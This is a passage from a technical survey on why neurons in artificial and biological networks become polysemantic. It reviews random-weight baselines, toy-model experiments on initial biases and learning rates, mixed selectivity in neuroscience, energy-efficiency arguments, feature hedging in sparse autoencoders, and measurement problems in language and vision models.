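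The rule resembles the winner-take-all dynamic under an L1 penalty. However, the competition is among the inputs to one neuron rather than among the neurons that could represent one feature, and more than one input can win. When Lindsay and colleagues strengthened only one group of inputs per neuron, mixing rose at first and then fell back as the other connections disappeared. The amount of mixing that remains therefore depends on how many inputs can win under the rule, and which inputs win depends on the random initial weights.

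The comparison suggests that random connections account for some of the mixing in this brain area, and that learning accounts for more of it. It doesn't show that the brain uses this learning rule, because Lindsay and colleagues chose the numbers of groups and steps to fit the same data.

### What an untrained language model already shows

If a random layer is polysemantic before training, finding a polysemantic neuron in a trained network does not show that training made it polysemantic. An untrained copy of the network is the natural baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this baseline to examine sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

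Heap and colleagues took language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions with random weights. Some had the weights from before training, while others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's residual stream. A separate language model wrote an explanation for each sampled latent, then used it to judge where in a text the latent was active.

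In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was narrower in the larger models than in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual embedding, and the explanations scored close to chance.

One likely reason is that random weights mix features without destroying them. If the input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $R$ gives $Rx = (RD)z$. The same few features are active, but along new directions. In toy experiments with a ReLU, random networks even seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

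In the random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads). In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Training had therefore reorganised the hidden layers, which is evidence against purely lazy training in these models.

Heap and colleagues remark that neurons in a random network may unsurprisingly be polysemantic, but their experiment studies latents and whole layers, so it doesn't measure how much of the initial mixing remains in individual neurons after training. The main consequence for incidental polysemanticity is that a layer can have interpretable latents even when no training has organised its neurons. Finding interpretable latents in a layer with polysemantic neurons therefore isn't enough to show that the network learned to pack many features into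 few neurons.

### Nearly equal loss with very different neurons

Rich training doesn't remove the influence of the initial weights either, because a task can have several good solutions. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, changing only the learning rate turned most of the neurons from polysemantic to monosemantic, with almost no effect on the loss.

The data had 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, so a typical input had eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, and a linear output layer. In the main task it had to recover the 512 features. In the others it had to produce a different random compression of them, or recover the absolute values of features that could be negative.

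The authors scored each neuron by activating each feature separately and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The more monosemantic networks had slightly lower loss, if anything, so polysemanticity did not improve performance. The authors could not work out how the most polysemantic networks computed their answers.

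The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases because the directions of different features overlap in the input. With 512 features in 64 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and it is typically about one eighth if the directions are random. A neuron that points exactly at one feature and has no bias responds with strength 1 to that feature, but also weakly to about half of the others. By a rough estimate, its own feature accounts for only 4% of its total response. With a bias of $-0.4$, it would respond to hardly any of the other features. In one of the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons responded only when their feature's value reached about 0.4.

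### Starting with silent neurons

The researchers used this observation to steer training. They started all the biases near $-1$. The typical input to a neuron was about one eighth, too small to overcome such a bias, so no neuron was active. Inactive neurons receive no gradient, so training would have stalled without a small decay on the biases, which slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to respond and learn normally. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be at a minimum of the original loss.

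Networks initialized this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was comparable or slightly lower. The exact starting value hardly mattered as long as it was below about $-1/8$. Above that, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. The method also worked with GELU, but the starting value had to be close to $-1$.

At its best setting, an L1 penalty on the activations made the networks about as monosemantic as the negative start did, but with somewhat higher loss. The penalty changes the loss, and therefore which solutions are best, while the negative start only changes which minimum of the original loss training reaches. The negative start's effect is an example of *path dependence*, meaning that the result depends on the route training takes through the space of weights as well as on the loss.

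The timing of the decay supports this reading. When features were very rare, the network learned them so slowly that the biases decayed before it had learned most of them. Fewer neurons became monosemantic, but slower decay brought the number back up. The absolute-value task showed the same problem, which the authors attribute to the task being harder to learn. Besides negative initial biases, the network needed a high learning rate or slow decay. The more monosemantic solutions also had lower loss on this task, so training sometimes reached a worse, more polysemantic solution.

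The authors suspect, with low confidence, that the different solutions are in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, the authors would have expected the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off. When features had unequal frequencies, the number of monosemantic neurons did keep rising at that stage, but the authors attribute this to the network still learning the rarest features.

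Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic neurons, which kept growing after the loss levelled off at about one neuron per feature. Networks with the negative start had slightly higher loss than those without it at 256 to 512 neurons, and lower loss above 512. The authors take this as tentative support for the usual explanation, that polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons. But their low-learning-rate networks were still polysemantic with two neurons per feature, which a shortage of hidden neurons can't explain.

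This experiment still has a shortage of input dimensions, with only 64 for 512 features. That shortage explains a group of polysemantic neurons that remained even in the cleanest networks. There were 65 of them with 64 input dimensions, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128. Together they computed a nearly linear function that improved the estimates by raising each output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. Because their polysemanticity serves a purpose, counting them with the accidentally polysemantic neurons would overstate the effect of the initial weights.

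These preliminary 2022 results on artificial data show that the initial weights and the learning rate can decide how polysemantic a network becomes. We can't tell from them how often this happens in networks trained on text or images, where nobody can list the features in advance.

### Perpendicular starting weights

If chance overlaps at the start cause polysemanticity, starting with perpendicular weights should reduce it. An unreviewed experiment on a personal website tested this on a small network with eight features and 12 hidden neurons per layer, using ten random seeds for each setting. It also varied the penalty, the activation function and the noise.

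In all three comparisons that changed only the starting weights, making them perpendicular lowered the experiment's interference score by 7% to 9%. The effect is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between seeds. In the baseline setting, the score fell from 8.70 to 8.11, while its standard deviation across seeds was 1.45. If the scores with perpendicular starting weights varied as much, the difference of 0.59 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.65.

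In the one comparison that changed only the penalty, switching from L1 to L2 reduced interference from 9.11 to 8.35, or about 8%. The headline reduction of 17.9% came from a comparison that also replaced ReLU with GELU. The L1 networks also fitted the training data several times worse, so the two penalties may not have been equally strong. Heavy-tailed noise, which the author had expected to reduce interference, raised it by 4.7% when it was the only change.

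The score also measures how much the directions overlap in the decoder of a sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden layer, rather than how polysemantic the neurons are. Like Marshall and Kirchner's measure, it can't detect a rotation of the hidden layer. The autoencoder had 16 latents for 12 dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. The experiment also applied its L1 penalty to the weights, whereas Lecomte, Thaman and their colleagues penalised activations. It therefore provides weak evidence about starting weights and little evidence about whether an activation penalty locks in collisions.

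### Neurons that learn faster than the rest

More recently, Wang (2026) proved in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* that the relative scale of each neuron's input and output weights at the start of training can decide whether neurons share a feature. The paper compares two networks that initially differ only in this scale. Their neurons all make the same initial contributions, and the trained networks make the same predictions. But in one network all the neurons share the learned feature, while in the other a single neuron acquires it and the contributions of the rest vanish.

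Such networks are easy to construct, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves its output unchanged. But it does change how fast the neuron learns. By the equations for a single neuron given earlier, the contribution $aw$ grows at a rate of

$$\frac{d(aw)}{dt} = (a^2 + w^2)\,e$$

For a fixed contribution, this rate is lowest when the two weights are equal. Suppose two neurons each contribute 0.01 at the start and together have to reach 1. If both have $w = a = 0.1$, they learn at the same speed and end up contributing 0.5 each. If we rescale one of them to $w = 0.01$ and $a = 1$, it starts out learning 50 times as fast as the other. It ends up contributing about 0.96, and the other about 0.04.

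The faster neuron wins because it removes the error the other would have learned from. Wang proves that, in a nonlinear model, this early advantage lasts until training converges, both for continuous training and for gradient descent with small steps. This process needs no sparsity penalty, unlike the winner-take-all dynamic of the L1 model.

In an ordinary network, the relative scale of input and output weights varies by chance from neuron to neuron. A neuron with a large output weight has an advantage on every feature it responds to, so if it starts out responding to two unrelated features, it might acquire both. Wang's experiments support part of this idea by showing that when two features compete, the relative scale also changes which neurons get which features.

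## Mixing that the task or the data favours

The initial weights matter most when several arrangements of features have about the same loss. But sometimes a mixed arrangement has a lower loss than any arrangement with one feature per neuron, and training may then produce polysemantic neurons from almost any initial weights. This can happen without a shortage of neurons or a chance overlap between features, so we have to rule it out before calling polysemanticity incidental. We can do so by comparing the mixed network's training loss with that of the best network that has one feature per neuron.

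### Multiplying two inputs

A network that has to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

Two neurons can compute the product $xy$ if one squares $x+y$ and the other squares $x-y$, because the product is a quarter of the difference between their outputs. For $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, they output 25 and 1, and a quarter of the difference is 6. ReLU neurons can't square a number exactly, but several of them together can approximate each square with straight segments. Each of those neurons depends on a sum or a difference of the two inputs, so it responds to both.

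Unmixed neurons can't compute the product $xy$, however many there are. If every neuron responds only to $x$ or only to $y$, and the next layer adds up their outputs, the result is $f(x) + g(y)$. Any function of this form has the same total over $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ as over $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but for the product these totals are 1 and 0. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, an unmixed layer can do no better than always output zero, which gives an average squared error of $1/9$. Mixing brings the error close to zero, so training strongly favours it.

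Whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on what we take the features to be. Each neuron responds to both $x$ and $y$ if we vary them one at a time, but to only one feature if we take the features to be $x+y$ and $x-y$.

This kind of computation is a poor explanation for the neurons that made polysemanticity puzzling, such as those that fire on both poetry and dice. Combining two inputs helps a network when the correct output depends on the combination. It is hard to think of an image label that depends on poetry and dice together, and these neurons respond strongly to either one alone.

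### Exclusive-or with and without a mixed neuron

Neuroscientists have argued more broadly that mixing helps computation. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, start from the exclusive-or problem, in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to multiplying the two conditions when each is written as $+1$ or $-1$, because the product is $-1$ exactly when they differ.

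Suppose one neuron responds to whether a sound is loud ($a = 1$) or quiet ($a = 0$), and another to whether an image has high contrast ($b = 1$) or low contrast ($b = 0$). A linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the neurons and compares it with a threshold, can't compute the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ from these two neurons. Its sums for $(a,b) = (0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to the same total as its sums for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the first two can't both be below the threshold while the last two are above it.

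Now add a neuron that responds only when both conditions hold, so that its output is $ab$. The readout $a + b - 2ab$ is correct for every input:

| $a$ | $b$ | Mixed neuron $ab$ | Readout $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the mixed neuron, a readout trained to minimise squared error can do no better than output ½ every time, for an error of 0.25. Adding the mixed neuron reduces the error to zero. A neuron that computed $a + b$ would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum. Fusi and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, the only kind that Lindsay and colleagues counted as mixed.

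They explain the benefit through the dimension of the population's activity. Each condition is a point whose coordinates are the activities of the neurons. With only $a$ and $b$, the four points lie in a plane, and a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 ways of labelling them 0 or 1, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The mixed neuron lifts one point out of the plane, so the points form a tetrahedron and a linear readout can produce all 16 labellings.

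The advantage of mixing grows quickly with the number of conditions. Two variables with $k$ values each give $k^2$ combinations, but Fusi and colleagues calculate that neurons specialised for one variable can span at most $2k - 1$ dimensions, including one for the offset from the origin. With ten values each, they span at most 19 dimensions for 100 combinations. The number of labellings a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the dimension.

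Recordings from monkeys fit this account. The two-picture memory task described earlier had 24 combinations of task type, first picture and second picture. By the same counting, specialised neurons could span at most 8 dimensions. The dimension estimated from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex reached the maximum of 24. It was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that it matters for behaviour, although this correlation doesn't prove it.

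*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports recordings from animals that had to combine a remembered cue with what they saw to find a reward. The direction of the reward was the exclusive-or of the two. Neurons that combined memory and vision nonlinearly represented this direction accurately, even in relatively small numbers.

### Benefits that the training loss may not include

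Training an artificial network favours mixing when the combination is part of the training task. For example, mixing lowers the loss if the output depends on exclusive-or and a linear layer reads the neurons. Mixing that would only make other tasks easier to learn later doesn't lower the current loss, so gradient descent doesn't favour it. Evolution or a lifetime of varied tasks might favour flexible codes in a brain, but training a network on a single objective doesn't necessarily do so. A language model might be an intermediate case, since predicting text involves many different tasks.

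Even when the task needs a combination of features, a deep network can compute it in one layer and keep features separate in others. High-dimensional activity also has a disadvantage. Fusi and colleagues point out that a readout often generalises better from a few examples when the activity has fewer dimensions, because there are fewer irrelevant variations for it to fit.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues for a benefit that depends less on the task. It finds that mixed codes represent information more reliably and efficiently, even without a linear readout, and predicts that brains use them widely. Mixing features would also benefit a noisy network if reconstruction errors contribute to its loss. However, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* found that linear separability was close to its maximum in every cortical region it examined, including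 the few sensory regions where neurons fall into distinct categories. We therefore can't infer how a region's individual neurons respond from its high separability.

### The cheapest code for non-negative neurons

A second line of work, from neuroscience, compares the energy a network uses with and without mixing when it can represent the features perfectly either way. Energy here is the average squared activity, summed over the neurons. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied neurons whose activity can't be negative, since a biological neuron can't fire a negative number of times. They proved that if the features are independent and the total variance of the neurons is fixed, the linear code with the least energy has at most one feature per neuron.

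Whether mixing lowers the energy depends on the bias that keeps each neuron from going negative. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both average zero, are uncorrelated, and range from $-1$ to $1$. A neuron for either feature alone needs a bias of 1. A neuron that holds $x_1 + x_2$ needs a bias equal to minus the lowest value the sum reaches. Apart from the biases, the mixed neuron has as much energy as the two separate neurons together, so it has lower energy overall only if its squared bias is less than $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

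If both features can be $-1$ at once, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, and $2^2 = 4$ is too much energy. If they never reach their lowest values together, a smaller bias may be enough. The table gives the total energy of two complete codes for the same features. One uses separate neurons for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the other uses mixed neurons for $0.71(x_1 + x_2)$ and $0.71(x_1 - x_2)$. Each neuron has the smallest bias that works.

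| Equally likely inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ | 4 | 6 |
| $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ | 3 | 2 |

The two codes are rotations of each other, so their weights have the same total size. The features are uncorrelated in both rows, and which code is more efficient depends only on which combinations of features can occur.

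Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this observation into an exact condition. Measure each feature from its average, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code separates the features if and only if every set of weights $u$ that combines two or more features satisfies

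$$\Big(\min\, \sum_i u_i x_i\Big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i u_j \langle x_i x_j\rangle \;>\; \sum_i u_i^2 \,(\min x_i)^2$$

where the minimum is over all the inputs in the data and $\langle x_i x_j \rangle$ is the average product of two features. The left side measures the cost of a mixed neuron and the right side the cost of separate ones. If even one set of weights breaks the inequality, the best code contains some mixing.

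A simpler sufficient condition is that every combination of the features' extreme values occurs in the data. The best code then separates the features, however strongly they are correlated. For two features, this means a plot of the data reaches all four corners of a rectangle. Dorrell and colleagues call such features *range independent*. In one of their tests, removing a single data point at a critical corner switched the best code from separate to mixed.

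Pairs of waves can favour either mixing or separate neurons, depending on the ratio of their frequencies. If one feature is $\cos t$ and the other is $\cos 2t$, the second is always 1 when the first is $-1$, so the two never reach their lowest values together. Their sum never falls below $-1.125$, and $1.125^2 \approx 1.27$ is less than 2, which favours mixing. If the ratio is irrational, both waves get arbitrarily close to $-1$ at the same time, which favours separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues found this pattern in recurrent networks that had to produce pairs of waves.

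### Tests of the range condition

The range condition explains the results of two rat experiments that had seemed to conflict. Both studied *grid cells*, neurons that fire at the points of a hexagonal lattice as an animal moves around. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards the rewards. Butler and colleagues alternated between rewards in specific places and rewards scattered at random, and the cells still represented only position.

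Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to reward and position being independent in one experiment but not in the other. Dorrell and colleagues object that they were not independent in either, since in both, some places were more likely to have rewards. But in the second experiment, every combination of position and reward could occur. When they trained recurrent networks on a mixture of rooms with fixed and random rewards, the neurons stayed separate until *all* the rooms had fixed rewards.

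Other experiments used networks with ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where it was within that region. Removing corner combinations from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners in place, even when the two changes made the outputs equally dependent on each other. The same pattern appeared in a network trained on realistic images.

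The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so a corner counts even if it occurs in only one input in a million. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the best code ignored very rare combinations. Two features that almost never occur together may therefore be encoded as if they never did.

### Poodles, dogs and unrelated features

In most accounts of polysemanticity, features are usually zero and never negative. If such features are unrelated, the energy argument favours giving them separate neurons. Suppose a neuron responds positively to two of them. Its energy equals that of two separate neurons plus an extra amount from the inputs with both features. The extra amount is zero if the features never occur together, so at best mixing uses the same energy as separation. Responding to the two features with opposite signs uses more energy, because the neuron then needs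 a bias that keeps it active on all the inputs with neither feature.

The result can change if one feature implies the other. Let "dog" be active on 10% of inputs and "poodle" on 4%, always together with "dog". A separate neuron for each feature gives a total energy of $0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14$. If one neuron responds to dogs other than poodles and the other to poodles, the total is $0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$, although the weights are somewhat larger. The inequality confirms that some mixing is optimal here. But the mixed features are closely related, so this doesn't explain why a neuron would respond to both poetry and dice.

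Mixing of this kind doesn't change the error on the task, and lowers the training loss only by reducing the penalty on activity. In the linear theory, a penalty on the weights alone isn't enough, because it favours perpendicular encodings but no particular rotation of them. Artificial networks are often trained with weight decay but much less often with a penalty on squared activity, so the energy argument applies more to brains, and to networks designed to resemble them, than to a typical language model.

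The proofs also have limits. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem, on features that the network receives only as mixtures, left out two necessary assumptions: that the neurons are linear functions of the features and that the total size of the readout weights is fixed. The current version of the paper corrects this. In their experiments with linear networks, features separated only when all the constraints were present, and replacing non-negativity with a sparsity constraint did not separate them. When they cubed the inputs of a deeper network, features stayed mixed in the early layers and separated only in the later ones. They attribute this to the nonlinear computation that the early layers had to do.

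An incomplete list of features can make a well-separated code look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron represented one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to both known objects. This apparent mixing would come from the analysis rather than the training loss.

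### Correlated features on one neuron

Correlation affects the best arrangement in another way when features have to share neurons. The calculation that Shi and colleagues made for two features on one neuron assumed that the features were independent. Suppose instead that each is active with probability $p$, and that both are active together with probability $c$. Using the same tied autoencoder without biases, we can compare three arrangements:

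| Arrangement | Expected squared error | $p = 0.05$, independent | $p = 0.05$, $c = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron reserved for one feature | $p$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Opposite signs, weights $+1$ and $-1$ | $2c$ | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Equal signs, weights 0.71 and 0.71 | $p - c$ | 0.0475 | 0.01 |

Opposite signs are best when the features are independent and rare, but equal signs are best when each feature accompanies the other 80% of the time, because the neuron then gives the right values for both features whenever they occur together. The best choice changes at $c = p/3$, when each feature accompanies the other a third of the time. Equal signs always hurt in the L1 model because no input contained two features.

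If there is a spare neuron, encoding features separately produces no error, however correlated they are. Correlation therefore doesn't favour sharing then, though it does determine how features share when neurons are scarce.

An L1 penalty on activity can favour putting two features on one neuron if they usually occur together. When both are active, two separate neurons have a total activity of 2, but a shared neuron with equal weights has an activity of only 1.41. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes in both cases, sharing gives a lower total loss if each feature appears without the other in less than a fraction $0.59\lambda$ of its occurrences. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each has to accompany the other at least 94% of the time. Features that occur together this often could reasonably count as a single feature, so this too produces neurons that mix related things.

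### Feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

A similar choice arises in sparse autoencoders that have too few latents or can use only a few at a time. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* analyses this choice for concepts that are either on or off and have perpendicular directions. The *rate* is the average number of active latents, and the *distortion* is the average squared reconstruction error. If each latent represents one concept and is active only when that concept is present, every active latent removes one unit of error, so rate and distortion add up to the average number of concepts in an input. With three concepts per input and two active latents, for example, the error is 1. A latent that represents two concepts can remove two units at once.

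In *feature hedging*, a narrow autoencoder uses a latent for two concepts together instead of reserving it for one. Chanin and colleagues had explained hedging by correlation, but the paper argues that the cause is co-occurrence, the probability that both concepts are active. Correlation measures how far that probability differs from what we would expect if the concepts were independent.

The simplest case has three concepts and two latents. A code without mixing represents concepts $j$ and $k$ and leaves out $i$, so its error is the probability of $i$. A hedged code has one latent for $k$ and another that is active only when $i$ and $j$ occur together, in which case it writes both. Its error is the probability that exactly one of $i$ and $j$ is active. Comparing the two errors gives the paper's condition for hedging, which simplifies to

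$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i)$$

Hedging is therefore better if $i$ is present in more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. The table shows this condition applied to three invented pairs.

| Pair | $P(i)$ | $P(j)$ | Co-occurrence | Correlation | Share of $j$ inputs with $i$ | Error without mixing | Error with hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, independent | 80% | 80% | 64% | 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
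| Poodle ($i$) and dog ($j$) | 4% | 10% | 4% | 0.61 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Rare, usually together | 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The first two pairs support the paper's claim about correlation, since hedging helps at zero correlation and hurts at 0.61. Whether hedging helps depends on how often $j$ is present when $i$ is, not on correlation itself or the raw probability of co-occurrence. Poodles and dogs co-occur more than four times as often as the rare pair, yet hedging helps only for the rare pair. For rare concepts, $j$ can accompany $i$ more than half the time only if the correlation is strongly positive, so correlation is still a useful guide in the sparse conditions that autoencoders are meant for.

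This example has more concepts than latents, so it is partly a case of shortage. A limit on the number of *active* latents can have the same effect even when there are enough latents. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents for the concepts "dog" and "poodle", but only one may be active at a time. With a latent for each concept, it misses one whenever a poodle appears, which gives an error of 0.04. If one latent stands for "dog and poodle" and the other for "dog" alone, the error is zero.

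In these cases mixing lowers the reconstruction error, so retraining from another random start is unlikely to remove it. The paper illustrates this with a small autoencoder that started with nearly monosemantic latents and became polysemantic as its error fell. It concludes that, unless we change the data, reducing polysemanticity raises the rate or the distortion. This holds for the best autoencoder of a fixed width. But in the paper's own model, a wide enough autoencoder with enough active latents could have separate latents and no error.

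The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true concepts. The paper used nine existing measures of interpretability to compare sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Gemma, a language model. Autoencoders with a lower rate and distortion were expected to be more polysemantic, but no measure clearly followed this pattern. For autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations, scores based on explanations written by a language model went the wrong way in 89% of comparisons. The paper concludes that the measures are poor. The trained autoencoders may instead fall short of the best ones. The theorem describes the best achievable combination of rate, distortion and polysemanticity, and doesn't predict how any two particular autoencoders should compare.

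## What trained language and vision models show

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model or an image classifier, so researchers have to judge from a neuron's responses which features it represents and whether they are related. We need to know how well researchers can measure polysemanticity in these models before asking how much of it could be incidental.

Some neurons almost certainly respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The paper attributes such neurons to the choice of axes, since features don't have to line up with individual neurons.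 That is an unlikely cause here because this layer's activations are averages of ReLU outputs, which can't be negative. Perpendicular features in a layer like this normally have separate neurons.

Whether two features are unrelated is often a matter of degree. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from *multifaceted* ones, which respond to many types of feature, related or not. One vision neuron in the paper responds to two related types of animal face and also to car bodies.

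Automated polysemanticity scores also depend on what counts as unrelated. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each of a neuron's typical examples as a vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. The neuron gets a high score if the vector sums of the two clusters point in different directions. Whether clocks and locks count as unrelated therefore depends on the network that produced the vectors.

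### The same word or the same meaning

A neuron in a language model can also look polysemantic because one word has several meanings. A neuron that is active for both "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside may just be responding to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much of the measured overlap comes from this. They took 407 words with clearly different senses from a corpus labeled by word sense, and compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither.

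| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice: most overlap | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside: 0.117 |
| **Different word** | two synonyms: 0.076 | two unrelated words: least overlap |

The numbers are average cosine similarities in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of nine models. In all nine, the smallest of which had 110 million parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning.

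To compare the two effects, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between the two middle cases by the difference between the extremes:

$$R = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both} - \text{neither}}$$

Word and meaning showed almost no interaction, so their effects roughly add up. The word's share of the overlap is then $(1+R)/2$. For LLaMA-2-70B, $R$ is 0.45, so the word accounts for about 73% of the overlap and the meaning for 27%. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the word's share falls from 87% to just under two thirds.

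Much of this effect probably comes directly from the input. The paper proposes that if the network adds to the effect, neurons should have a higher $R$ than the raw word embeddings. The embeddings score between 0.71 and 0.88, higher than most of the neurons, yet the paper concludes that the effect is not merely inherited. These numbers better fit a signal that enters with the word and fades as later layers compute the meaning.

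Some sparse autoencoder latents also mix word senses. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the latents active for these words responded about equally to two senses. In GPT-2, quadrupling the number of latents from 32,000 to 128,000 hardly changed the share, though we would expect a clear drop if a shortage of latents were the cause.

But the test for such latents can't distinguish a latent for the word "bank" from one that has nothing to do with the word. The paper's main example responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Because it responds to so many words, it isn't a detector for any one of them, although Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form.

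A neuron that responds to different inputs because they share a word is responding to a single feature, the word. This overlap is not evidence that the network compresses unrelated concepts into one neuron, and it is not incidental polysemanticity either. For neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word, though these inputs all contain ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word form in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons lost the label in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Most of the flagged neurons still need an explanation.

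### Thresholds and ranges of activation

The threshold for saying that a neuron responds to something can also create overlap. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they responded to each class of text and called the top 30% *salient* for that class. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was salient for more than one class. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, more than 60% of the salient neurons were salient for both classes.

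If the two lists were independent, they would still share 30% of their neurons, or 5% at a threshold of 5%. A looser threshold therefore raises the measured polysemanticity even if the network stays the same. Two other things probably increased the overlap. First, all the texts are film reviews, so a neuron that responds to film reviews in general is salient for both classes. Second, the "neurons" here are coordinates of the hidden state that one layer passes to the next. A few of these coordinates can have far larger values than the rest, as the work on Adam showed, and could rank near the top for every class.

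Haider and colleagues also found that a neuron's activations for each class form a roughly normal distribution with its own average. The distributions of different classes overlapped little in the most salient neurons, more in lower-ranked neurons, and considerably in early layers. Editing a neuron only within the range typical of one class, instead of switching it off, reduced the unintended effect on other classes by up to 25 percentage points.

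The strength of a neuron's response only partly helps to tell classes apart. If two classes are equally common and their average responses are two standard deviations apart, the best cutoff misclassifies 16% of the texts. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, it misclassifies 31%.

The shape of the distributions tells us more about the causes of polysemanticity. In a Llama model, the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset, which is close to the normal distribution's 3. By the earlier formula, a neuron carrying one feature that is active on 10% of inputs would have a kurtosis of 18, and a neuron carrying two such features with opposite signs would have a kurtosis of about 9. A neuron would need roughly 15 to 90 independent features of equal strength to have a kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0. This estimate is rough because the features that define a class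 are common within it. These neurons therefore look like mixtures of many features, unlike the pairs that chance collisions produce under an L1 penalty.

### Concepts that the observer doesn't recognise

One neuron in the Llama model responded mainly to science and technology news. Its strongest responses were to technology stories with a business side, such as one about subscription plans for wireless internet. The neuron may track a single graded property that cuts across the researchers' categories.

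The same could be true of many neurons that seem polysemantic. Someone who had never heard of wind chill might find a neuron that responds to both low temperatures and strong winds, and conclude that it mixes two things. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials with marks around the edge, so two of the three things that activated the second ResNet50 neuron may be one feature, though the third, birds, is harder to explain this way.

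This objection could explain away any polysemantic neuron, because we can always name whatever a neuron responds to. One way to limit it is to compare networks trained on the same data. A concept that is useful for the task should appear again in another network, but a chance pairing usually shouldn't. In the L1 model with 256 features and 256 neurons, each run produces about 64 shared neurons, and there are 32,640 possible pairs of features, so two runs would have a pair in common only about one time in eight.

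### Neurons that recur across training runs

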